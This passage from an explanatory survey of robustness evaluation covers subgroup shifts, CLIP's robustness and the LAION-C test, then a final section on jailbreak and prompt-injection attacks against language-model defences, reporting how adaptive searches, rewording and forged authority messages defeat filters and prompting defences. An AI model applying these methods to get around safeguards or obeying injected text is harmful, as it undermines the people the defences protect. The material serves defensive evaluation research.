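| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

At level 4, CAD scored slightly higher than Mixup, although the difference is within the variation between runs. At level 6, Mixup led by more than ten points. The ranking also depends on the network. With the much larger ResNet-50, ordinary training beat both methods at all three levels.

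Training on a strong shift does not always protect against a weaker shift of the same kind. It did for noisy digits, but models trained on clean digits and the largest rotations could do worse at the smallest rotations than models that had seen no rotation. On CIFAR-10, training on the darkest level of simulated poor light reduced accuracy even on unaltered pictures. A single average over all strengths would hide these differences, so Li and colleagues recommend testing across a wide range of strengths.

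### The mix of subgroups

A model's average accuracy can fall when hard pictures become more common in the test, even if its accuracy on each kind of picture stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 97% of pictures in a group that makes up 95% of the test, and on 40% of the rest. Its average is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 40, or about 94%. The average falls to 68.5% if the two groups become equally common, and to 40% if only the rare group remains.

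It cannot fall further through a change in the mix. Let *a_g* be the accuracy on group *g* and *q_g* that group's share of the data. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so

$$\sum_g q_g\,a_g\;\ge\;\sum_g q_g\,\min_k a_k\;=\;\min_k a_k$$

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mix of the same groups, and a mix containing only the worst group reaches it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the same argument for the loss in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The bound can be too pessimistic if the evaluator knows something about the mix. In the example, if the rare group never exceeds 20% of the data, accuracy cannot fall below 85.6%.

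Sagawa and colleagues measured how much a network's average accuracy can differ from its accuracy in the worst group. They pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching each bird to its natural background. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. When the task was to recognise blond hair in the celebrity portraits of CelebA, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training portraits.

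Training networks to minimise the loss of the worst group, a method called group DRO, made no difference on CelebA at first. The network had memorised the training pictures, so its loss was almost zero in every group and group DRO had nothing left to reduce. Stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, with average accuracy at 91.8%. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered average accuracy on the original mix by three points and raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points.

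A pooled score can hide the same trade-off in text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict equally well in different settings. The test included a misleading cue about an actor. Ordinary training scored 75.9% without the cue, 87.0% when the cue pointed to the right label and 57.4% when it pointed to the wrong one. IRM scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. If the three conditions are equally common, ordinary training scores three points higher on average, but almost ten points lower in the worst condition.

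Evaluators need labelled examples from every group to calculate the bound. Some methods estimate accuracy on new data without labels, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that they fail on datasets whose subgroups combine a label with a strongly but misleadingly correlated attribute. Small groups are also sensitive to labelling mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) corrected the labels of three bird species in the waterbird data, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

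The bound also assumes that the pictures within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption on CelebA by choosing photos so that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. Their version of group DRO, trained to handle changes within groups, reached 72.1% in the worst group.

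## CLIP and tests whose image types were already in its training data

ImageNet classifiers lose some accuracy on new photographs and far more on drawings, and for years few training methods helped much. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which lost much less. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes its training on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that came with them. Researchers have since investigated whether CLIP is accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture, or whether its training data already included pictures like those in the tests.

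### The 2021 result

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The networks train on batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. The training rule pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other 32,767 captions.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short description *t* of each class, such as "a photo of a lion". The predicted class is the one whose description best matches the picture:

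$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP classifies an image by computing the cosine between the image's embedding and the embedding of each class's text description, then choosing the class with the highest cosine. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Classifying images this way is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

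Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, sketches, video frames and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures by up to 75%. For example, if an ordinary classifier fell from 76% to 36%, a CLIP model that also started at 76% but had a 75% smaller gap would fall only to 66%.

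Fitting a new final layer to ImageNet's labelled images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted test sets. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which was collected using ImageNet's method, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on sketches. Someone who compared the two versions only on ImageNet would have seen three years' worth of progress and missed these losses.

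Radford and colleagues suggested the large, varied training set and the use of captions only as possible causes. They also warned that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that appear in both its training data and the test.

### Testing the possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five differences between CLIP and ordinary classifiers: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of written class descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs of images and captions and penalises mismatched ones.

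To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one network to match the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual labels for the same pictures. The two had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts), much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first network with OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

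They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model. They first trained a network on only the pictures from YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. They then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 11% of pictures whose captions mentioned exactly one class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection.

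The other candidates did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Some class descriptions raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no extra robustness. Dataset size was also an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the source of the training images, and Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness to that source's greater diversity.

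In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on data from six web sources and found that each source had its own strengths. Pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Models trained on a mixture of YFCC and LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, were less robust than models trained on the better of the two sources and more robust than models trained on the other, even when the combined set was twice as large. Diversity alone does not explain these results very well, because the mixture should then have beaten both sources. The results fit better with the idea that a source helps most on tests that resemble it.

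### Copies and near-duplicates

A training set can resemble a test to different degrees. It may contain exact copies of test pictures, or near-duplicates that differ only by a small crop or shift. It may contain different pictures with similar content and style, such as another pencil sketch of a violin. Or it may share only a style with the test, such as when it contains thousands of sketches of other objects but no picture that closely matches one in the test.

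Copies can explain very little of CLIP's result, as simple arithmetic shows. If a share *s* of the test pictures also appear in the training data, the inflation in the overall score is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}=s\,\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{overlap}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for images that also appeared in CLIP's training data and found a median overlap of 2.2%. If a model were right on every overlapping image and on 60% of the rest, an overlap of that size would raise its accuracy by only 0.9 points. The largest increase they measured was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with a 12.1% overlap. Their detector may have missed some copies among the 400 million training images, but it would have had to miss a great many to explain a difference of tens of points.

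The similar but not identical pictures needed a different experiment. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, worked with LAION, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training data. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's training set had them for only 0.04%. They then made LAION as unlike the test as ImageNet is:

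1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the cosine between embeddings from an existing CLIP model.
2. They removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining pictures, together with ImageNet's own.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so roughly 31 points of a 36-point advantage remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity between training and test pictures was not the main explanation for the advantage. They acknowledged that sketches of other objects remained in the data, and did not claim to have measured accuracy on a style that was new to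 the model.

### Training without drawings

A year later, many of the same researchers removed the style itself. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions are drawings, paintings and similar images with flat or simplified textures. The team used these labels to build automatic filters, set to be right about 98% of the time.

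By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of LAION's pictures were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's. The 2023 experiment's collection that was pruned against all six tests still contained at least 11 million renditions. The team used the filters to build one training set of 57 million natural pictures and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the natural-picture tests.

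The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests for models trained on 57 million pictures each.

| Training pictures | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing under a quarter of the natural pictures in the training data with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than a point. In effective robustness, the model trained only on natural pictures matched ordinary LAION models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but fell well behind them on ImageNet-R and sketches. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's success with drawings, but not its success with unusual photographs. The web training data may well have included unusual photographs too, but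 the experiment did not separate them out.

Cleaning the tests also affected the result. The natural-only model had scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, partly because some of the "renditions" were ordinary photographs.

Adding more natural images did not seem to help. On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples, whether the training set held 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger training sets. That is plausible, but OpenAI's training set was seven times the size of their largest.

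Even so, 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so some of what a model learns from photographs carries over to drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much more carries over from other artistic styles. They trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and tested them on sketches of the same classes.

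| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural only | 19.5% |
| Natural and other styles (clip art, paintings and so on), no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The other styles alone provided about 43% of the improvement from including everything. This is real generalisation to a new style, although clip art and sketches have much in common. The other styles did not help on very crude doodles.

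Training on sketches of only some classes could even lower accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of classifying any sketch as one of those classes. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects outside the list of possible answers, accuracy rose by almost nine points.

### A second reference test

A model's effective robustness depends on which test is used as the baseline. The usual baseline is ImageNet, but zero-shot CLIP models are not trained specifically for it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the baseline can reverse the comparison between models. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the baseline, but less robust when the baseline was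 a test drawn from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a baseline that doesn't match its training data, so the curve predicts a lower score on the shifted pictures, and the actual score looks better by comparison.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two baselines at once. If *x* is accuracy on ImageNet and *y* is accuracy on a test drawn from the other training source, the prediction is

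$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), expit is its inverse, and the weights come from a regression over many models. For models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. With ImageNet accuracy alone, the regression accounted for 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding LAION accuracy raised this to 98%. Some larger CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded still had an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, but it had been 39.8 points with the single baseline.

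Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) considered this objection in *Interpreting CLIP* and kept ImageNet as their baseline, because CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers is beyond doubt there. Both baselines are defensible, but they answer different questions. CLIP does much better on drawings than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest, but about as well as its combined accuracy on ImageNet and web pictures would suggest. Since the web pictures are drawn from LAION and presumably include drawings, the second baseline already includes some of the benefit of training on them.

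### LAION-C

Like drawings, blurry and compressed images now appear in training data. ImageNet-C, the standard test of damaged pictures since 2019, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs. It was a good test of unfamiliar damage for models trained on ImageNet's mostly clean pictures. But the web is full of blurry and badly compressed images, and Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) easily found LAION pictures resembling each main type of damage in ImageNet-C.

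They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with overlapping figures.
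- Stickers pastes on small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and at the highest, either people or a standard mid-sized network could do no better than guess. The test uses only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take it too. Nineteen students, who had practised on different distortions, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer.

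Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the distortions are new to web-trained models. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because its designers adjusted the distortions to be difficult. The effect of further training is more persuasive, since a large CLIP-based model's average accuracy rose from 57% to 88% when the team trained it on pictures with these same distortions. The distorted pictures must therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them, which the model had evidently not already learned to use.

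The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best person" row takes the highest human score for each distortion separately.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (best model) | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
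| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

On unfamiliar distortions, EVA-G scored 48 points higher than ResNet-50 and 12 points higher than the best people. This counts against the view that newer models are robust only to what was in their training data. If they were, EVA-G's score should have dropped back towards ResNet-50's. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, also scored higher than the average person.

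However, EVA-G's lead over the best people comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. It scored lower than they did on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues suggest that some models cope well with covered objects because their training included filling in hidden parts of pictures. If so, the shapes and stickers were not completely new to those models. At the highest strength, stickers cover more than 90% of the object, so a correct answer probably relies on the background that is still visible. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, which suggests that models and people use different cues.

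Web data alone was not enough for a high score. A mid-sized CLIP-based model trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while a model of similar size trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, though the two models also differ in how finely they divide up a picture. The choice of test also affects how models rank. Among 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, so about one pair in six changed order.

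### Broad data as a route to robustness

Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues consider the choice of training data a promising way to make models robust. This makes sense for users, since a museum sorting scanned engravings has no reason to prefer a model that has never trained on engravings. Other methods have been less effective. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the best combination of altered training pictures added 10.7 points on ImageNet-R. Adding real renditions gained 23 points in the 2024 experiment, though on different tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that a standard method for making a network ignore style left CLIP performing worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

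The museum can use CLIP's score on sketches to estimate its accuracy on similar sketches, as long as copies of the test pictures in the training data have not inflated the score. Other sketches in the training data are not a problem for the museum, because training on them will also help CLIP with the museum's collection. Stronger evidence, from a model that did not train on the style in the test, is needed by someone who claims that CLIP recognises objects in any style, or by an engineer who expects a system to encounter conditions that nobody has photographed yet. For them, the relevant figure is closer to the natural-only model's 17.8%, or to Kempf and colleagues' 30.1% if the training data covers related styles.

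Broad datasets also need to be much larger to cover rare things well. In *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises linearly as the number of training examples grows exponentially. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 added ten points, adding another ten would take 10,000 examples. OpenAI's original CLIP labelled only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched its training data and found almost no images that looked like those digits.

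Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test's image types were in a model's training data. Researchers could run the experiments that removed near-duplicates and renditions because LAION is public, but they can only infer from this similar data how the results apply to OpenAI's own CLIP. Shi and colleagues' method also requires knowing what every model trained on. When a developer keeps its training data private, evaluators can still invent new distortions, as Li and colleagues did, but these stay new only until someone trains on them. Li and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

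## Language-model defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers of defences for language models often test them on a static attack set, a list of attack inputs collected beforehand. Running such a list takes little compute and gives every defence the same test. But a real attacker can study a defence and keep trying until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the researchers had helped to break image-classifier defences in much the same way years earlier.

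### The twelve defences

The defences belong to four families:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text.
- Training defences, such as MetaSecAlign, teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
- Filters, such as PIGuard and PromptGuard, are separate classifiers that block whatever looks like an attack.
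- Secret-knowledge defences, such as MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues considered both white-box and black-box attackers and allowed them a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way that encryption is. They used automated attacks that adjust after each result, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

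The table shows prompt injection results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email while reading text that an attacker may have altered.

| Defence | Family | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |

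These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The next table compares two models under the same static attack and the same automated search.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
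| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so even a useless defence would get a perfect score in that test. PromptGuard apparently had no effect on that model, since the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with or without it. The static attack was less misleading about Spotlighting on Gemini-2.5 Pro, because Spotlighting gave almost no benefit even against that attack.

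### Why fixed lists reward overfitting

The static attack in that table is a single template. A defence can score well against it by recognising features of the template that have little to do with what makes an attack work. Many designers also use known attacks to build their defences, so the test resembles the training data. Such a test is less useful here than in most of machine learning, where future inputs tend to resemble past ones, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that the designers did not anticipate. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

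They warn against using their figures to rank defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. Their 98% attack success rate against RPO, a prompting defence, is for getting harmful answers, while the 71% against PIGuard is for hijacking a model that uses tools. A defence might also have a lower rate because the chosen attack was poorly suited to it.

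The twelve defences do not include systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases, and they add that such systems can do only a limited range of tasks. The retest is therefore strong evidence that near-zero scores on static sets are unreliable, but not that every possible defence fails.

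### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per combination. In every combination, at least one person succeeded.

The comparison favours the people, because the search had one run at each combination, while sometimes hundreds of people tried the same one. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the result shows the value of many different attackers, but is weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search. The search also ran on a 2025 model, and newer models are stronger attackers.

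### Scoring only the first attempt

An evaluator can also miss failures by stopping too early. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios for *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In one scenario, the defending model reviews a scientific paper and the attacker controls the authors' reply to reviewers. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the result of each, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Three models each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

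| Defending model | Success on first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same contests. Someone who scored only the first attempt would have concluded that all three models were almost immune.

The increase could come from learning or from having more tries. Jain and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that record succeeded in none of 36. Learning therefore mattered a great deal in those scenarios, although 36 contests are too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent without it.

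They also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The saved attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A fixed set of attacks built from one model's failures can therefore make another model look much safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts to it.

The overall rates average out large differences between scenarios. In a repeat with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a previous user's secret 30 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. When the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, the attack succeeded 26 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against Claude Opus 4.6.

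### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

More recent models resist old attacks very well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. Some attacks put the request into one of six fixed templates. In the persuasion attack, another model reworded each request once, without access to the target's reply. In the tree search attack, that model wrote several versions of each request and revised them based on the target's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

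| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The template rates are per attempt, with six attempts per request, so they look lower than the others. But even if every success had been on a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5.

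Feedback explains only part of the gap between templates and tree search. The persuasion attack uses no feedback, yet it did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. About half of tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, when it had little feedback to use. New wording seems to matter too, presumably because developers have trained their models against the well-known templates.

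Across the persuasion and tree-search attacks, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, so a newer version was not always more robust. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because a stronger attacker would not explain why tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests (5.5%, down from 10.2%). Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible, but not its exact size.

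Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded nearly as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, which suggests that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from not replying. Its advantage under persuasion remained when only prompts that got a reply were counted. The success rates over all prompts are still better for estimating risk, because giving no reply also prevents harm.

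### Stronger attackers and defences outside the model

Other studies from 2026 also mostly find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, against defences on a small model, static attacks had an average success rate of 21.7% and adaptive attacks 41.8%. The choice of test cases may explain some of this gap, because the static test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 that were known to be vulnerable.

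Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attacking model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Attacks on it succeeded 13% of the time with a limit of 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. A robustness score can therefore go out of date as better attackers become available, even if the defending model stays the same.

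Defences outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from a persistent adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, because a program can search for them, but a similar check for harmful advice is harder to write.

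*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent, which restricts a model's use of tools from outside the model, held up against an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. An attacker could have used the standard attack instead, so 2.6% cannot be the worst case. The study tried one hand-made adaptive attack and calls the contrast with other defences suggestive.

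### Upper and lower bounds

Practical and worst-case results can differ widely even when the attack method is the same. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked small models by adding 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each of 50 harmful requests. They tuned the attack either on the undefended model or on the model with its defence. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused.

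| Defence | Attack tuned on the bare model | Attack tuned on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for unnatural-looking text | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The filter works very well against attackers who don't know about it but is useless against those who can tune their attacks to it. Chen and colleagues say these defences can still have practical value despite the zeros, because real attackers usually know less.

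The figures of 80% and 82% are probably loose upper bounds, because randomness hampers attacks here as it does with image classifiers. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated lower bounds for detectors of harmful requests. The detector examines many copies of a request, each with some tokens hidden at random. Let *p* be the share of copies that it flags, *β* the chance of hiding each token, and *d* the number of tokens that the attacker replaces. With probability *β*^*d*, the masking hides all the replaced tokens, and the copy is then just like a masked copy of the original. Even if every other copy fools the detector, the share that it flags is at least

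$$p_{\text{attacked}}\ge p-(1-\beta^d)$$

With *p* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 10% for one replaced token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. The guarantee is useful only if the detector raises an alarm at very low shares. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so the guarantee covers at most four replaced tokens. When they raised it to 10%, the average guarantee fell to zero.

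With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered about two replaced tokens on average. It could hardly have covered many more in such short requests, because the researchers judged that changing about three tokens was enough to remove the harmful meaning. For attacks that add 20 tokens, the true robustness of the randomised defences could be almost any value below the measured 80%.

### Attacker cost and ordinary users

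Most people who misuse a chatbot do not have unlimited time and detailed knowledge of its defence. Supporters of weaker tests argue that a filter can be worthwhile if it stops casual attackers and makes the others spend more. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters a useful but limited component that blocks some unsophisticated attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack in a category the same number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may expose the attacker.

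Nasr and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much each defence adds to the attacker's cost, and what it costs ordinary users. These are the results for Gemini-2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Median queries before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% |

The medians exclude cases where the attack never succeeded, so they understate the benefit of the better defences. Even so, Spotlighting hardly slowed this attacker. PIGuard made successful attacks more than three times as long, but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the model completed.

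Results from the human competition are more favourable to MELON. With one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But the success rate on Gemini-2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the people who attacked the model with and without it probably differed in skill or practice. These comparisons are only a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes.

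Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured security and usability separately. They collected about 280,000 prompts from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They score a defence as

$$V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R$$

where *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of ordinary users who finish without being blocked, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to those users. Suppose that a strict defence stops 95% of attackers and lets 80% of users finish, while a mild one stops 80% and lets 99% finish. The strict one scores higher if *λ* is below about 0.44, and the mild one scores higher above that. A bank might choose the strict defence and a recipe site the mild one, although both have the same attack results.

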